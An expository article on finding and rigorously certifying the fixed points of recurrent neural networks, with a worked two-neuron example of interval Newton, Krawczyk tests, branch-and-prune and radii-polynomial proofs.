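Stubenrauch and colleagues ran between 1.5 and 10 billion searches per network. They accepted points with a speed below 10⁻⁶, removed duplicates, and recorded how many successful searches it took to reach each new point. At first almost every successful search found a new point. Later most found repeats, so the curve of successful searches against distinct points became steeper. They fitted the curve with a function that rises to infinity at a finite number of points, and took that number as the estimated total.

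The totals compared with theory are therefore extrapolations. For some networks, such as those with g = 5 and no input, the number of fixed points found was still far from leveling off after billions of searches. In these poorly sampled networks, the searches were also biased, tending to find points closer to the origin first.

Yang, La Camera and Mongillo (2025), in *On the relationship between equilibria and dynamics in large, random neuronal networks*, studied ReLU networks of up to 200 neurons with a constant positive input and weights that are negative on average. These networks become chaotic when the standard deviation of the weights, before scaling for network size, exceeds √2. Above that threshold, a large network typically has exponentially many fixed points, all saddles. At a standard deviation of 2.5, fewer than 4% of the eigenvalues at a typical fixed point are unstable.

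They ran Newton's method from 1 to 10 million random starting states per network. ReLU allows a better test than a speed threshold, because each neuron is either on or off and the network is linear as long as the on/off pattern doesn't change. For each candidate, the program solves that pattern's linear equations for a fixed point and checks that the solution has the same pattern. Apart from rounding errors in the solution, this proves that the fixed point exists. The pattern also identifies duplicates without a distance rule.

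Yang and colleagues kept adding starting states until the searches had found each known fixed point 30 times on average. In 50 networks of 200 neurons they found 51,575 fixed points, or about 1,030 per network. The growth of their counts with network size agreed fairly well with their theory. They calculated separate growth rates for the average network and the typical one, since a few networks with unusually many fixed points can raise the average. The two rates differed only slightly over the range they studied.

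Some fixed points are much harder to find than others, so an average of 30 hits per point doesn't show that none was missed. If all were equally easy to find, the chance of missing a given one would be about e⁻³⁰, or 1 in 10 trillion. But a point that searches reach at one thirtieth of the average rate has a 37% chance of going unseen, and at a thousandth of the average rate the chance is 97%. Unseen points don't lower the average, because the program averages only over the points it has found.

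A count that levels off is good evidence that more starting states of the same kind will rarely lead to new fixed points. But it can't rule out a large number of fixed points that together attract very few of the searches. Missing a few percent of the points hardly matters when testing a theory of growth rates, but a claim to have found every point is false if even one is missing.

### Do trained networks have far fewer?

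The theory covers random weights, and training changes them. Whether trained networks usually have far fewer fixed points is still an open question.

Published lists of fixed points for trained networks are often short. Sussillo and Barak's incomplete list for a network of 1,000 neurons has 26 points. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* found that networks of different designs often share the same arrangement of fixed points when they learn the same task, which would make sense if the task determined most of the points. But the searches behind such lists could have missed many others. Yamaguti and Nakamura, for example, used six starting states per rhythm, which is far too few to tell a 100-neuron network with a handful of fixed points from one with 40,000.

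Longer lists are also hard to interpret. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) reports about 500 approximate fixed points for each network design, spread along a one-dimensional curve. That number probably depends more on how densely the search sampled the curve than on how many exact fixed points exist. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) explains that trained networks may have slow points instead of exact fixed points because training lasts a finite time, so a state only needs to hold still for about that long.

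Training can also add fixed points. In *Random weights of DNNs and emergence of fixed points*, Berlyand, Krupchytskyi and Slavin (2026) studied deep networks as maps from a space to itself, not recurrent networks trained on a memory task. They found that fixed points emerged during training when the initial weights came from a distribution in which very large values are rare.

If a piecewise-linear network has a low-rank weight matrix, fewer on/off patterns can contain its fixed points. According to *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024), the number of these patterns grows as a power of the number of neurons when the rank stays constant, rather than exponentially.

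## A two-neuron network worked by hand: interval Newton, Krawczyk and branch-and-prune

Two neurons are enough to show how a program computes bounds that hold throughout a region, and a reader can check every step with a pocket calculator.

In this network each neuron receives only the other's output, with weight 2 and no bias. Its fixed points are the solutions of

x₁ = tanh(2x₂), x₂ = tanh(2x₁)

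We can count the fixed points in advance. Since tanh preserves signs, x₁ and x₂ are both positive, both negative or both zero. Suppose they are positive. Substituting the second equation into the first gives x₁ = φ(x₁), where φ(t) = tanh(2 tanh(2t)). For positive t, tanh is increasing and strictly concave, and so is φ. If φ had two positive fixed points p and q, its graph would meet a straight line at three points, (0, 0), (p, p) and (q, q), which is impossible for a strictly concave graph. So there is at most one positive solution. Setting both x₁ and x₂ to the single neuron's positive fixed point, about 0.9575, gives that solution, because this value satisfies t = tanh(2t). By symmetry there is also exactly one negative solution, so the network has three fixed points, including the origin.

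The network therefore has three fixed points, (0, 0) and ±(0.9575, 0.9575). In continuous time the outer two are attractors and the origin is a saddle, so the indices sum to 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, as they should. When updated in discrete steps, the network can also alternate forever between two states that are not fixed points. A program that doesn't use concavity should find the same three fixed points.

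### Computing with intervals

The program looks for the zeros of F(x) = x − tanh(Wx), which is the velocity with its sign reversed. Its two components, the residuals, are

F₁ = x₁ − tanh(2x₂), F₂ = x₂ − tanh(2x₁)

Interval arithmetic, which dates from the 1950s, computes with intervals instead of numbers. The rules follow from asking which results are possible:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
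- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] · [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd
- tanh([a, b]) = [tanh a, tanh b], because tanh is increasing

If a program evaluates a formula by these rules, the resulting interval contains the formula's value at every point of the starting box. Alefeld (2009) writes in *Verified Numerical Computation for Nonlinear Equations* that nearly all applications of interval arithmetic rely on this property.

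In the box [0.3, 0.5] × [0.5, 0.7], the term 2x₂ lies in [1, 1.4], so tanh(2x₂) lies in about [0.76, 0.89] and F₁ lies in about [−0.59, −0.26]. This interval doesn't contain zero, so a single evaluation shows that the box has no fixed point, and the program discards it.

Computers round their results, so the program rounds every lower endpoint down and every upper endpoint up, which is called outward rounding. The intervals become slightly wider but still contain every possible true value. *Gaussian Belief Propagation and Periodic Jacobi Matrices on Trees* (Watanabe, 2026) uses a simple method, which computes each endpoint normally and then moves it outward to the next number the computer can represent. For tanh, the program also needs a proven bound on the error of the computer's tanh function, not a measured estimate like Katz and Reggia's.

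If the intervals for both residuals contain zero, the box may or may not contain a fixed point. On the box [0.2, 0.5]², both residuals lie in about [−0.56, 0.12]. The first is zero at about (0.5, 0.275) and the second at about (0.275, 0.5), but no state in the box makes both zero. The two intervals don't prove this, so a program that relies on residuals alone has to split the box. One cut at x₁ = 0.35 is enough. F₁ is at most −0.02 in the left half and F₂ is at most −0.10 in the right half, so the program can discard both halves.

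Intervals can also be too wide because the rules treat each occurrence of a variable as if it could vary independently. For X = [−1, 1], the expression X − X gives [−2, 2], although x − x is always zero. Equivalent formulas can also give different intervals, as Breiding, Rose and Timme (2020) show in *Certifying zeros of polynomial systems using interval arithmetic*. With x in [−1, 0], y = 1 and z in [0, 1], the formula (x + y)z gives [0, 1], while xz + yz gives [−1, 1].

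The two-neuron network avoids this problem because each residual contains each coordinate only once, but when a neuron feeds back on itself, its coordinate appears twice in its residual. For x − tanh(2x) on [0.2, 0.5], interval arithmetic gives about [−0.56, 0.12], while the true values run only from about −0.27 to −0.18. The excess shrinks with the box, so splitting eventually overcomes it.

Splitting also rules out slow points that a speed threshold would wrongly accept as fixed points. For the neuron with weight 2 and bias 0.54, the residual test discards every interval narrower than about 0.0035 around the slow point near −0.711. Slower points require narrower intervals and therefore more computation, but the test still proves that the discarded intervals contain no fixed point. Alefeld gives an example from a related kind of problem, in which a candidate satisfies all the conditions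 to within 6 × 10⁻⁶, yet an interval test proves that there is no exact solution within 0.25 of it.

### A Newton step for a whole box

Residuals can show that a box is empty but not that it contains a fixed point. For that, the program needs derivatives.

Newton's method improves an estimate m of a zero x of f by moving to m − f(m)/f′(m). By the mean value theorem, x = m − f(m)/f′(ξ) for some unknown ξ between m and x. The interval version replaces f′(ξ) with an interval that contains every value of f′ on an interval X containing m and x, so the result must contain x.

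For the single neuron, f(x) = x − tanh(2x) is about −0.0062 at 0.95, the midpoint of [0.9, 1], and its slope over the interval lies between 0.79 and 0.86. The interval Newton step gives about [0.9572, 0.9579]. Because this result lies inside [0.9, 1], it proves both that a fixed point exists there and that it is the only one in the interval, which took two separate arguments earlier.

With several neurons, F′(X) is a matrix of intervals that contains the Jacobian of F at every state in the box X. For a point m in X, usually its center, the interval Newton operator is

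N(X) = m − F′(X)⁻¹F(m)

Here F′(X)⁻¹F(m) stands for a box that contains J⁻¹F(m) for every matrix J in F′(X). The operator requires all these matrices to be invertible. The Krawczyk operator replaces the interval inverse with a single ordinary matrix Y, usually an approximate inverse of the Jacobian at m:

K(X) = m − Y·F(m) + (I − Y·F′(X))(X − m)

Krawczyk published it in 1969, and in 1977 Moore recognized that it could prove existence and uniqueness, according to Breiding and colleagues. Both operators support the same three conclusions:

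- Every zero of F in X lies in the result.
- If the result and X have no point in common, X contains no zero.
- If the result lies in the interior of X, X contains exactly one zero.

The first conclusion comes from a version of the mean value theorem. For any x in X, F(x) − F(m) = J(x − m), where J is the average of the Jacobian along the line from m to x. Each entry of J is an average of numbers from one interval, so J belongs to F′(X). If F(x) = 0, then x = m − J⁻¹F(m), which lies in N(X). For the Krawczyk operator, define g(x) = x − Y·F(x). The same formula gives

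g(x) = m − Y·F(m) + (I − YJ)(x − m)

so g(x) lies in K(X) for every x in X. At a zero of F, g(x) = x, so the zero itself lies in K(X). The second conclusion follows at once.

The third has two parts, existence and uniqueness. If K(X) lies inside X, then g maps X into itself, and Brouwer's theorem gives a state x in X with g(x) = x, so Y·F(x) = 0. To conclude that F(x) = 0, we need Y to be invertible. Uniqueness requires every matrix in F′(X) to be invertible. Any two zeros x and y in X satisfy 0 = F(x) − F(y) = J(x − y) for some J in F′(X), and since J is invertible, x = y.

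Strict containment supplies both. Let w_i be the width of X in coordinate i. The width of K(X) in that coordinate is at least Σ_j |(I − YJ)_ij| w_j, and it is less than w_i because K(X) lies in the interior. Now suppose YJ sent some nonzero vector v to zero, so that v = (I − YJ)v. Choose the coordinate i where |v_i|/w_i is largest, and call this ratio t. Then

|v_i| ≤ Σ_j |(I − YJ)_ij| |v_j| ≤ t Σ_j |(I − YJ)_ij| w_j < t w_i = |v_i|

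which is impossible. So YJ is invertible, and therefore Y and J are too. The user doesn't have to check this separately, as *Existence of SRB measures for some Rössler systems* (2026) also points out when it applies the test to a two-dimensional map.

For the interval Newton operator, we use the map x − J⁻¹F(x), which equals m − J⁻¹F(m) and so always lies in N(X). Brouwer's theorem again gives existence. Uniqueness follows from the invertibility of the Jacobian, which the operator already requires. The survey article *Interval Fixed Point Theory* (Kearfott, 1998) likewise uses a classical fixed-point theorem for existence and a regular (invertible) Jacobian for uniqueness.

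If the result overlaps X but does not lie inside it, the test does not establish how many zeros X contains. The program can still discard the part of X outside the result, since no zero lies there.

### The two operators on the same boxes

Take X = [0.94, 0.97]² with center m = (0.955, 0.955). Both residuals at m are about −0.00209. The Jacobian has 1 on the diagonal, and its other two entries lie between −0.178 and −0.158 throughout the box. With Y as the inverse of the Jacobian at m:

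- m − Y·F(m) is about (0.95751, 0.95751), an ordinary Newton step.
- The last term of the formula adds at most 0.00018 in either direction.
- K(X) is therefore about [0.9573, 0.9577]².

This lies in the interior of X, so X contains exactly one fixed point, and K(X) locates it to within 0.0004. Repeating the step on the smaller box, with a new Y, gives a box about 5 × 10⁻⁸ wide. Convergence is quadratic, as in ordinary Newton's method, so near a regular zero the new width is roughly proportional to the square of the old one.

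The interval Newton operator gives about [0.95747, 0.95754]² on the same box, about six times narrower than the Krawczyk result. The Krawczyk result is usually wider, as Kearfott (1998) notes in *Interval Newton Methods*. But the Newton operator requires enclosing the solutions of a linear system with interval coefficients, and finding the narrowest such enclosure is NP-hard in general. So programs use interval Gaussian elimination or a similar method, often after multiplying the system by an approximate inverse. Elimination can fail because it has to divide by an interval containing zero, even when F′(X) contains no singular matrix. According to Alefeld (1994), in *Inclusion methods for systems of nonlinear equations*, Krawczyk introduced his operator to avoid this problem. It needs only one ordinary matrix inverse, which can be approximate.

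The residuals could not exclude the box [0.2, 0.5]². The off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian there lie between −1.72 and −0.83, so F′(X) contains the singular matrix whose off-diagonal entries are both −1, and the basic interval Newton operator is undefined. The Krawczyk operator is still defined and gives about [−0.84, −0.34]², which is disjoint from the box, so the program can discard the box without splitting it.

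Splitting is still necessary with either operator. Alefeld gives an example in two variables where the box [1.1, 1.9]² contains exactly one zero, but the interval Newton step returns a result that covers the whole box, so repeating the step does not shrink the box.

The tests can also prove that fixed points exist near the candidates found by a numerical search. Alefeld suggests running ordinary Newton's method until it has nearly converged, then testing a box centered on the latest estimate, with a half-width equal to the length of the last step. For our network, a Newton step from (0.94, 0.94) gives about (0.9576, 0.9576), and the test succeeds on the resulting box. A program could do the same for every candidate from a speed-minimizing search. (Radii polynomials serve a similar purpose in larger networks.) Passing the test proves that a fixed point exists and is locally unique, but doesn't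 show whether the search missed any.

A single test can also cover a range of weights if the program replaces each weight with an interval. With both weights set to [1.99, 2.01], the Krawczyk result on [0.94, 0.97]² is about [0.956, 0.959]², which lies inside the box. Every network in that range therefore has exactly one fixed point in the box. This is useful when the stored weights are rounded.

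### Branch-and-prune on the whole square

Completeness requires an account of every state that could be a fixed point. All fixed points of a two-neuron tanh network lie in [−1, 1]², so the program starts with that square on its work list. It then repeats the following steps until the work list is empty:

1. Take a box X from the work list and compute the residuals over it. If one of them excludes zero, discard X.
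2. Compute K(X). If it doesn't meet X, discard X. If it lies in the interior of X, move X to the list of verified boxes.
3. Otherwise, replace X with the part of it that lies in K(X).
4. If the remaining box is narrower than a chosen minimum width, move it to the list of undecided boxes. If not, cut it in two and return both halves to the work list.

The search is complete because no step loses a fixed point. At the start, the work list covers the whole square. Steps 1 and 2 discard only boxes proved to contain no fixed points. Step 3 removes only the part of X outside K(X), which contains none either. Step 4 removes nothing, since both halves include their common edge. So every fixed point always lies in a box on one of the three lists. When the work list is empty, every fixed point lies in a verified or an undecided box. If there are no undecided boxes, the verified boxes contain all the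 fixed points, with exactly one in each.

Eleven boxes are enough for the two-neuron network if a person chooses the cuts. The table lists six, and the other five mirror its last five rows because F(−x) = −F(x).

| Range of x₁ | Range of x₂ | Bound over the box | Fixed points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [−0.4, 0.4] | [−0.4, 0.4] | K(X) within [−0.36, 0.36]² | one |
| [−0.4, 0.4] | [0.4, 1] | F₁ below −0.26 | none |
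| [0.4, 1] | [−1, 0.66] | F₂ below −0.004 | none |
| [0.4, 0.86] | [0.66, 1] | F₁ below −0.006 | none |
| [0.86, 1] | [0.66, 0.93] | F₂ below −0.007 | none |
| [0.86, 1] | [0.93, 1] | K(X) within [0.956, 0.959] × [0.954, 0.962] | one |

The eleven boxes together cover the square. Three contain one fixed point each and eight are empty, which agrees with the concavity argument. A program would normally use more boxes because it cuts by a fixed rule, but the proof doesn't depend on how the cuts were chosen.

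Always cutting boxes in half causes trouble here, because the origin becomes a corner of four boxes. Every result for these boxes contains the origin, so none can lie in the interior of its box, and further halving leaves the origin at a corner. A simple remedy is to cut off-centre. According to its *API* documentation, the JuliaIntervals root-finding package cuts each side at 127/256 of its length by default, so it divides [−1, 1] at −1/128 instead of 0. The solver in Imbach (2016), *A Subdivision Solver for Systems of Large Dense Polynomials*, instead enlarges each box slightly before testing it. Enlarged boxes can overlap, so two of them may contain the same fixed point. To check, the program can shrink both results until either they are disjoint, which means there are two fixed points, or one lies inside the other's box, which means there is one.

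With such a remedy, the method finishes without undecided boxes if every fixed point has an invertible Jacobian, the minimum width is small enough and the arithmetic is precise enough. Near each fixed point, a small enough box passes the Krawczyk test. Everywhere else in the square, at least one residual is bounded away from zero, so small enough boxes fail the residual test. *Certified Numerical Real Root Isolation of Zero-dimensional Multivariate Real Nonlinear Systems* (2022) states the same guarantee for its subdivision method.

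In practice, the minimum width affects how many zeros the search can prove. The JuliaIntervals package marks each box it returns as "unique" or "unknown" and guarantees that the rest of the search region has no zeros. Its *roots interface* guide applies it to cos(x)·sin(1/x) between 0.05 and 1, where the function has six zeros. With the default tolerance of 10⁻⁷, it proves all six. With a tolerance of 0.01, it returns two unique boxes and four unknown ones. With 0.1, it returns three boxes, all unknown, because they are too wide to separate the zeros. A version that uses only residuals and splitting can never mark a box as unique, however small the tolerance.

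Sharper bounds can greatly reduce splitting. Imbach compared different bounds on random polynomial systems. For five equations of degree 4, plain interval evaluation needed 576,107 boxes and 39.6 seconds, while bounds that also used second derivatives needed 104,373 boxes and 10.7 seconds. The reduction was smaller for two equations of degree 64, from 1,286 boxes to 855.

A proof of completeness doesn't always require searching a whole region. Breiding and colleagues used Krawczyk tests to certify 3,264 real zeros of a polynomial system already known from algebra to have at most 3,264 zeros, so none could be missing. Tanh networks usually have no known exact upper limit of this kind.

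Another shortcut is to reduce the number of unknowns before splitting. Watanabe counted the positive fixed points of Gaussian belief propagation, an inference algorithm that passes messages along the edges of a graph. For two specially built graphs, with 34 and 100 edges, the problem reduces to finding the zeros of a function of one variable. The program bisected an interval until every piece was irrelevant, free of zeros or proved to contain exactly one. This gave totals of 6 and 10 fixed points. Watanabe then confirmed each fixed point with a Krawczyk test on the full system, which has one unknown per edge.

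*Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) combines branch-and-prune with interval Newton steps for a different purpose: to find the first time at which one of several functions reaches zero. The only unknown in that search is time, while a search for fixed points has one unknown per neuron.

### Singular fixed points

Changing both weights from 2 to 1 defeats the method. The equations become x₁ = tanh(x₂) and x₂ = tanh(x₁). Since |tanh(t)| is less than |t| except at 0, the origin is the only fixed point. The Jacobian of F there is

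[ 1 −1 ]
[ −1 1 ]

which sends the vector (1, 1) to zero, so it is singular.

No box around the origin can pass either test, however small it is. F′(X) contains the singular Jacobian, so N(X) is undefined. K(X) can't lie in the interior of X, because that would prove every matrix in F′(X) invertible. The program can't discard the box either, since it contains a fixed point. It can only keep splitting the box until it reaches the minimum width, then report the last box as undecided.

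Many undecided boxes can also remain around the origin. Along the diagonal x₁ = x₂ = t, the residuals are only about t³/3, so they stay close to zero over a long stretch. If the program uses residuals alone and stops at a width of 10⁻⁶, it can't discard any of the roughly 29,000 boxes on the diagonal between t ≈ −0.014 and t ≈ 0.014. The Krawczyk operator removes nearly all of them, because it excludes any box at least a few box widths from the origin.

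Researchers call such a pile-up of small boxes the cluster effect, and it can occur near regular solutions too. The survey *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (2017) reports that overcoming it requires bounds whose error shrinks at least as fast as the square of the box width. It also describes exclusion regions, boxes around a known solution in which a Krawczyk or similar test proves there is no other solution, so the program can remove them from the search.

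The Jacobian must be singular at a bifurcation, where a small change in the weights makes fixed points merge, vanish or split. By the implicit function theorem, a fixed point with an invertible Jacobian moves smoothly when the weights change slightly, and no other fixed point appears near it.

With both weights equal to 0.999, our network has one fixed point. At 1.001 it has three, at the origin and near ±(0.055, 0.055), all with invertible Jacobians. Either change allows the program to finish, but the two answers differ, and neither proves anything about the network with weight exactly 1. The work also increases near the singular case. With weight 2, a square centered on the origin can pass the Krawczyk test if its half-width is below 0.44, but with weight 1.001 the limit is about 0.032.

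If the two weights are a and b, the Jacobian at the origin is singular only when ab = 1. These pairs form a curve in the plane of possible weights, so a random change to weights on the curve almost certainly moves them off it. *A Numerical Algorithm for Zero Counting. I* (2007) calls a system ill-posed if arbitrarily small changes can alter its number of real zeros. The paper's counting algorithm may never halt on such a system.

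When two fixed points merge and vanish, even existence is hard to prove with rounded arithmetic. For the neuron with weight 2, this happens at a bias of about 0.533. An interval calculation that allows for any uncertainty in that bias includes cases with zero, one and two fixed points near the merger. Special methods, such as those in *Verified Error Bounds for Isolated Singular Solutions of Polynomial Systems* (2012), can handle some singular solutions, but the standard Newton and Krawczyk tests can't.

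It can help to study the whole family of solutions instead of one parameter value. For this neuron, x = tanh(2x + b) is equivalent to b = artanh(x) − 2x, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The curve of b against x is smooth where the two fixed points merge, and has a turning point there. Liu and Xie (2026) took a similar approach in *Symmetric Central Configurations in the Concave 4-Body Problem*. They studied arrangements of four bodies that keep their shape while moving under gravity, and described one kite-shaped family, with two pairs of equal masses, by a single distance. Using Krawczyk tests, they proved that this family has two arrangements when the mass ratio is below about 1.0027, one at that value and none above it.

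A continuous curve of fixed points is worse, because the Jacobian is singular at every point on it. F stays zero along the curve, so the Jacobian sends the curve's tangent direction to zero. The simplest case is one ReLU neuron with weight 1 and no bias, x → max(0, x), which leaves every nonnegative number fixed. With a weight of 0.999 or 1.001, only 0 remains fixed.

The program can at best cover such a line with a chain of undecided boxes, and halving the minimum box width roughly doubles their number. *Branch-and-Prune Search Strategies for Numerical Constraint Solving* explains that boxes can cover a continuous set of solutions, but it's often impossible to prove that every point in them is a solution. *A proof of Jones' conjecture* (2018) uses the method on a one-parameter family of solutions and reports that the cluster effect becomes much harder to handle there.

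A trained network is unlikely to have an exactly singular fixed point, but training can produce one that is nearly singular. Sussillo and Barak's averaging network drifted slowly along a surface of slow points. For a network to drift that slowly, its Jacobian must map vectors along the surface to nearly zero. Branch-and-prune would have to split much of such a surface into very small boxes, even if the surface contained only a few exact fixed points.

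## Existence proofs in networks of up to 400 neurons

Most of the computation in branch-and-prune goes to regions that contain no fixed point. If a numerical search has supplied a candidate, a single test on a small region around it can prove that a fixed point exists there. Such a test remains feasible with hundreds of neurons. *Computer Validation of Neural Network Dynamics* (Kuehn and Queirolo, 2022) reports tests of this kind on recurrent networks with up to 400 neurons. The weights were random, though, and the proofs concerned the onset of oscillations around a fixed point known in advance.

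### Where oscillations begin

The study uses a design called the antisymmetric recurrent network. In continuous time, without inputs or biases, it follows

dx/dt = tanh(Ŵx), with Ŵ = W − Wᵀ + γI + P

Wᵀ is the transpose of W, I is the identity matrix and γ is a number that the designer sets. Kuehn and Queirolo drew the entries of W and of a smaller perturbation P from normal distributions. The equation has no −x term, so its fixed points are the solutions of Ŵx = 0. If Ŵ is invertible, x = 0 is the only fixed point, which can be proved without a computer.

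The program looked for Hopf bifurcations, values of γ at which a pair of complex eigenvalues of the Jacobian crosses the imaginary axis. There, a periodic orbit, a closed loop that the state can travel around forever, branches off from the equilibrium. The Jacobian at zero is Ŵ. The eigenvalues of W − Wᵀ are all purely imaginary, so without P every pair would cross at γ = 0, and adding P spreads the crossings over different values of γ.

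To find them, the program solves for the state x, the parameter γ, the frequency λ, and the real and imaginary parts of an eigenvector, v and w. With f for the velocity and J for its Jacobian, the equations are

f(x, γ) = 0
Jv + λw = 0
Jw − λv = 0
φ·v = 0 and φ·w = 1

The first three lines contain n equations each. The last line uses a fixed vector φ to select a single eigenvector, because otherwise any multiple of it would also be a solution and no solution would be isolated. The system therefore has 3n + 2 equations in 3n + 2 unknowns, or 1,202 of each for 400 neurons.

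For the 400-neuron network, the numerical search found 200 candidate bifurcations, and the program proved that 198 of them exist. A proof fails if Ŵ is singular at the bifurcation, which the paper describes as rare, and a failed proof doesn't mean the candidate is false. For a network of 20 neurons, the program proved that ten bifurcations exist. MatCont, a standard program that follows solutions while a parameter changes, found only nine, mainly because some lie very close together. It identified the proved bifurcations when started in the right place.

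A full Hopf bifurcation also requires that no other eigenvalue lie on the imaginary axis and that the first Lyapunov coefficient be nonzero. Most of these checks succeeded. Every coefficient was positive, so the periodic orbits are unstable. Simulations started near one of these orbits follow it briefly and then move away.

This network is an unusually easy case. With the equilibrium fixed at zero, the equations reduce to

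(W − Wᵀ + P)u = (−γ + iλ)u, where u = v + iw

so each bifurcation value is minus the real part of an eigenvalue of one fixed matrix. An ordinary eigenvalue routine would have listed all ten bifurcations of the 20-neuron network at once, and since a 20 × 20 matrix has at most ten complex pairs, there can't be an eleventh. For fixed points, the study matters mainly because it shows the test working with 1,202 unknowns. Kuehn and Queirolo's code also accepts networks without the antisymmetric structure, and they proved Hopf bifurcations in several six-neuron examples, including one with three layers.

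### The radii-polynomial test

Suppose x̄ is a candidate for a zero of F, and A is a matrix that approximates the inverse of the Jacobian DF(x̄). The test studies the map

T(x) = x − A·F(x)

which takes an approximate Newton step. If A is invertible, T leaves a state unchanged exactly when F is zero there. The aim is to prove that T is a contraction on a ball around x̄, using three numbers:

- Y is an upper bound on ‖A·F(x̄)‖, the distance that T moves the candidate.
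- Z1 is an upper bound on ‖I − A·DF(x̄)‖, the error in the approximate inverse.
- Z2 limits how fast the Jacobian changes: ‖A·(DF(x) − DF(x̄))‖ ≤ Z2·‖x − x̄‖.

(In the Krawczyk formula for the two-neuron network, Y stood for the matrix that is called A here.)

The derivative of T at x is I − A·DF(x), which equals

[I − A·DF(x̄)] − A·[DF(x) − DF(x̄)]

Within distance r of x̄, its norm is therefore at most Z1 + Z2·r, so T multiplies distances inside the ball by at most that factor. For any x in the ball,

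‖T(x) − x̄‖ ≤ ‖T(x) − T(x̄)‖ + ‖T(x̄) − x̄‖ ≤ (Z1 + Z2·r)·r + Y

If the right-hand side is less than r, which means that

Y + Z1·r + Z2·r² < r

then T maps the ball into itself. Dividing by r shows that Z1 + Z2·r is below 1, so T is also a contraction. By Banach's theorem, T has exactly one fixed point in the ball.

Z1 is below 1, so A is invertible by the same reasoning as for the Krawczyk test. The ball therefore contains exactly one zero of F.

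The radii polynomial is p(r) = Z2·r² − (1 − Z1)·r + Y, and the test succeeds wherever it is negative. If Z1 < 1 and 4·Y·Z2 < (1 − Z1)², that is the range between its two roots:

r± = [(1 − Z1) ± √((1 − Z1)² − 4·Y·Z2)] / (2·Z2)

The smaller root bounds the error in the candidate, and the larger root gives a radius around the candidate within which there are no other zeros. *Star-shaped periodic solutions of a system of delay differential equations* (2026) uses a slightly sharper version, which halves the Z2 term in the polynomial and checks Z1 + Z2·r < 1 separately. This version works with a candidate about twice as rough.

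The Krawczyk test, as stated in *A priori bounds for certified Krawczyk homotopy tracking* (2025), uses the same map T but encloses the derivative of T over one chosen box. The radii polynomial replaces this enclosure with the formula Z1 + Z2·r, which holds for every r, so one calculation gives a range of radii. Lessard, in *Rigorous verification of saddle-node bifurcations in ODEs*, names two advantages over a Krawczyk-based test: most of the estimates are explicit formulas derived by hand, and the time-consuming interval computations can be left until the end of the proof.

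### A recipe for any candidate

The fixed points of a tanh network are the zeros of F(x) = x − tanh(Wx + b). The Jacobian of F is I − D·W, where D is the diagonal matrix of tanh's slopes at Wx + b. The maximum norm is convenient here. The norm of a vector is its largest coordinate in absolute value, the norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values, and the balls are boxes with equal sides.

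In this norm, Z2 has a simple formula. If every coordinate of x changes by at most r, every entry of Wx changes by at most ‖W‖·r. The slope of tanh changes at a rate of at most 4/(3√3), or just under 0.77, which is the maximum of |tanh″|. Each entry of D therefore changes by at most 0.77·‖W‖·r. Multiplying by W on one side and by A on the other gives

Z2 = 0.77·‖A‖·‖W‖²

The candidate can come from any numerical search, including speed minimization. The proof then takes five steps:

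1. Refine the candidate with Newton's method.
2. Compute an approximate inverse A of the Jacobian at the refined candidate.
3. Use interval arithmetic to bound ‖A·F(x̄)‖ and ‖I − A·DF(x̄)‖ from above, which gives Y and Z1.
4. Compute Z2 from the formula, rounding up.
5. Check that Z1 < 1 and 4·Y·Z2 < (1 − Z1)², and compute the range of radii.

The first two steps can use ordinary arithmetic because mistakes there only make Y and Z1 larger, which can cause the proof to fail but can't make it wrong.

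The two-neuron network with both weights equal to 2 provides a check. For the rough candidate (0.955, 0.955), with the first step skipped, both residuals are about −0.00209, ‖A‖ is about 1.20 and ‖W‖ is 2. This gives Y ≈ 0.0025 and Z2 ≈ 3.7, with Z1 zero apart from rounding. The product 4·Y·Z2 is about 0.04, far below 1, and the proof holds for all radii from about 0.0025 to 0.27. So the true fixed point lies within 0.0026 of the candidate in each coordinate, and the square [0.69, 1.22]² contains no other. A single Newton step would reduce Y to about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

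The formula for Z2 uses the largest curvature of tanh everywhere, which makes it quick to compute but narrows the range of radii. Around the origin of the same network, it proves uniqueness up to a radius of 0.32, while the Krawczyk test works up to 0.44. The range can be widened by choosing a largest radius R in advance and bounding the curvature only within it, as Kuehn and Queirolo and Lessard do. With R = 0.4, the curvature near (0.955, 0.955) is at most 0.57, and the upper end of the range rises from 0.27 to 0.36.

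A slow point fails the test. The neuron with weight 2 and bias 0.54 has one near −0.711, where the derivative of F is about 0.0009. A is therefore about 1,100, Y is about 4 and 4·Y·Z2 is about 56,000, but the test requires 4·Y·Z2 to be below 1. A nearly singular fixed point can also fail, so a failed test does not rule out a fixed point.

Larger networks make Z2 larger, but usually not large enough to make the proof fail. In a random network of 1,000 neurons with coupling strength 1.5, the largest row sum of absolute weights is about 40, which makes Z2 about 1,200·‖A‖. If ‖A‖ is 100, the proof needs Y to be below about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Newton's method in double precision normally makes Y far smaller than that. But the upper end of the range would be only about 8 × 10⁻⁶, so uniqueness would be proven only in a tiny region.

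A successful proof applies to the network with its weights exactly as stored and an exact tanh. A program that runs the network rounds at every step, so it may settle at a state near the fixed point or keep switching between several such states.

### Certifying stability

For the fixed point to be an attractor, the eigenvalues of D·W at that point must all have real parts below 1 (in continuous time) or magnitudes below 1 (in discrete steps). The proof locates the fixed point only to within a small radius, so the entries of D·W are intervals, and the eigenvalue bounds must hold for every matrix whose entries lie in those intervals.

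Sometimes a norm of D·W is enough to prove stability, because no eigenvalue can exceed it in magnitude. For the fixed point near (0.955, 0.955), the two nonzero entries of D·W lie between 0.166 and 0.186 throughout the box with the smallest proven radius. All eigenvalues of D·W are therefore below 0.19 in magnitude, so the fixed point is stable in both versions.

For a matrix with a larger norm, Lessard applies the radii polynomial again. An eigenvalue μ and its eigenvector v solve Mv − μv = 0. Fixing the largest coordinate of v isolates the solution, and the radii polynomial then gives a small disc that contains a true eigenvalue. An n × n matrix has only n eigenvalues, so n disjoint discs of this kind enclose them all. Counting the discs on the unstable side gives a proven number of unstable directions. If a disc crosses the boundary, the count is undecided.

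Lessard applied this method to the Hodgkin–Huxley model, four equations for the electrical activity of a squid's nerve fiber. At one equilibrium, the eigenvalues lie in discs around −32.03, −0.93, −0.56 and 0, each with a radius below 4 × 10⁻¹¹. The disc around zero is expected because two equilibria merge at that point.

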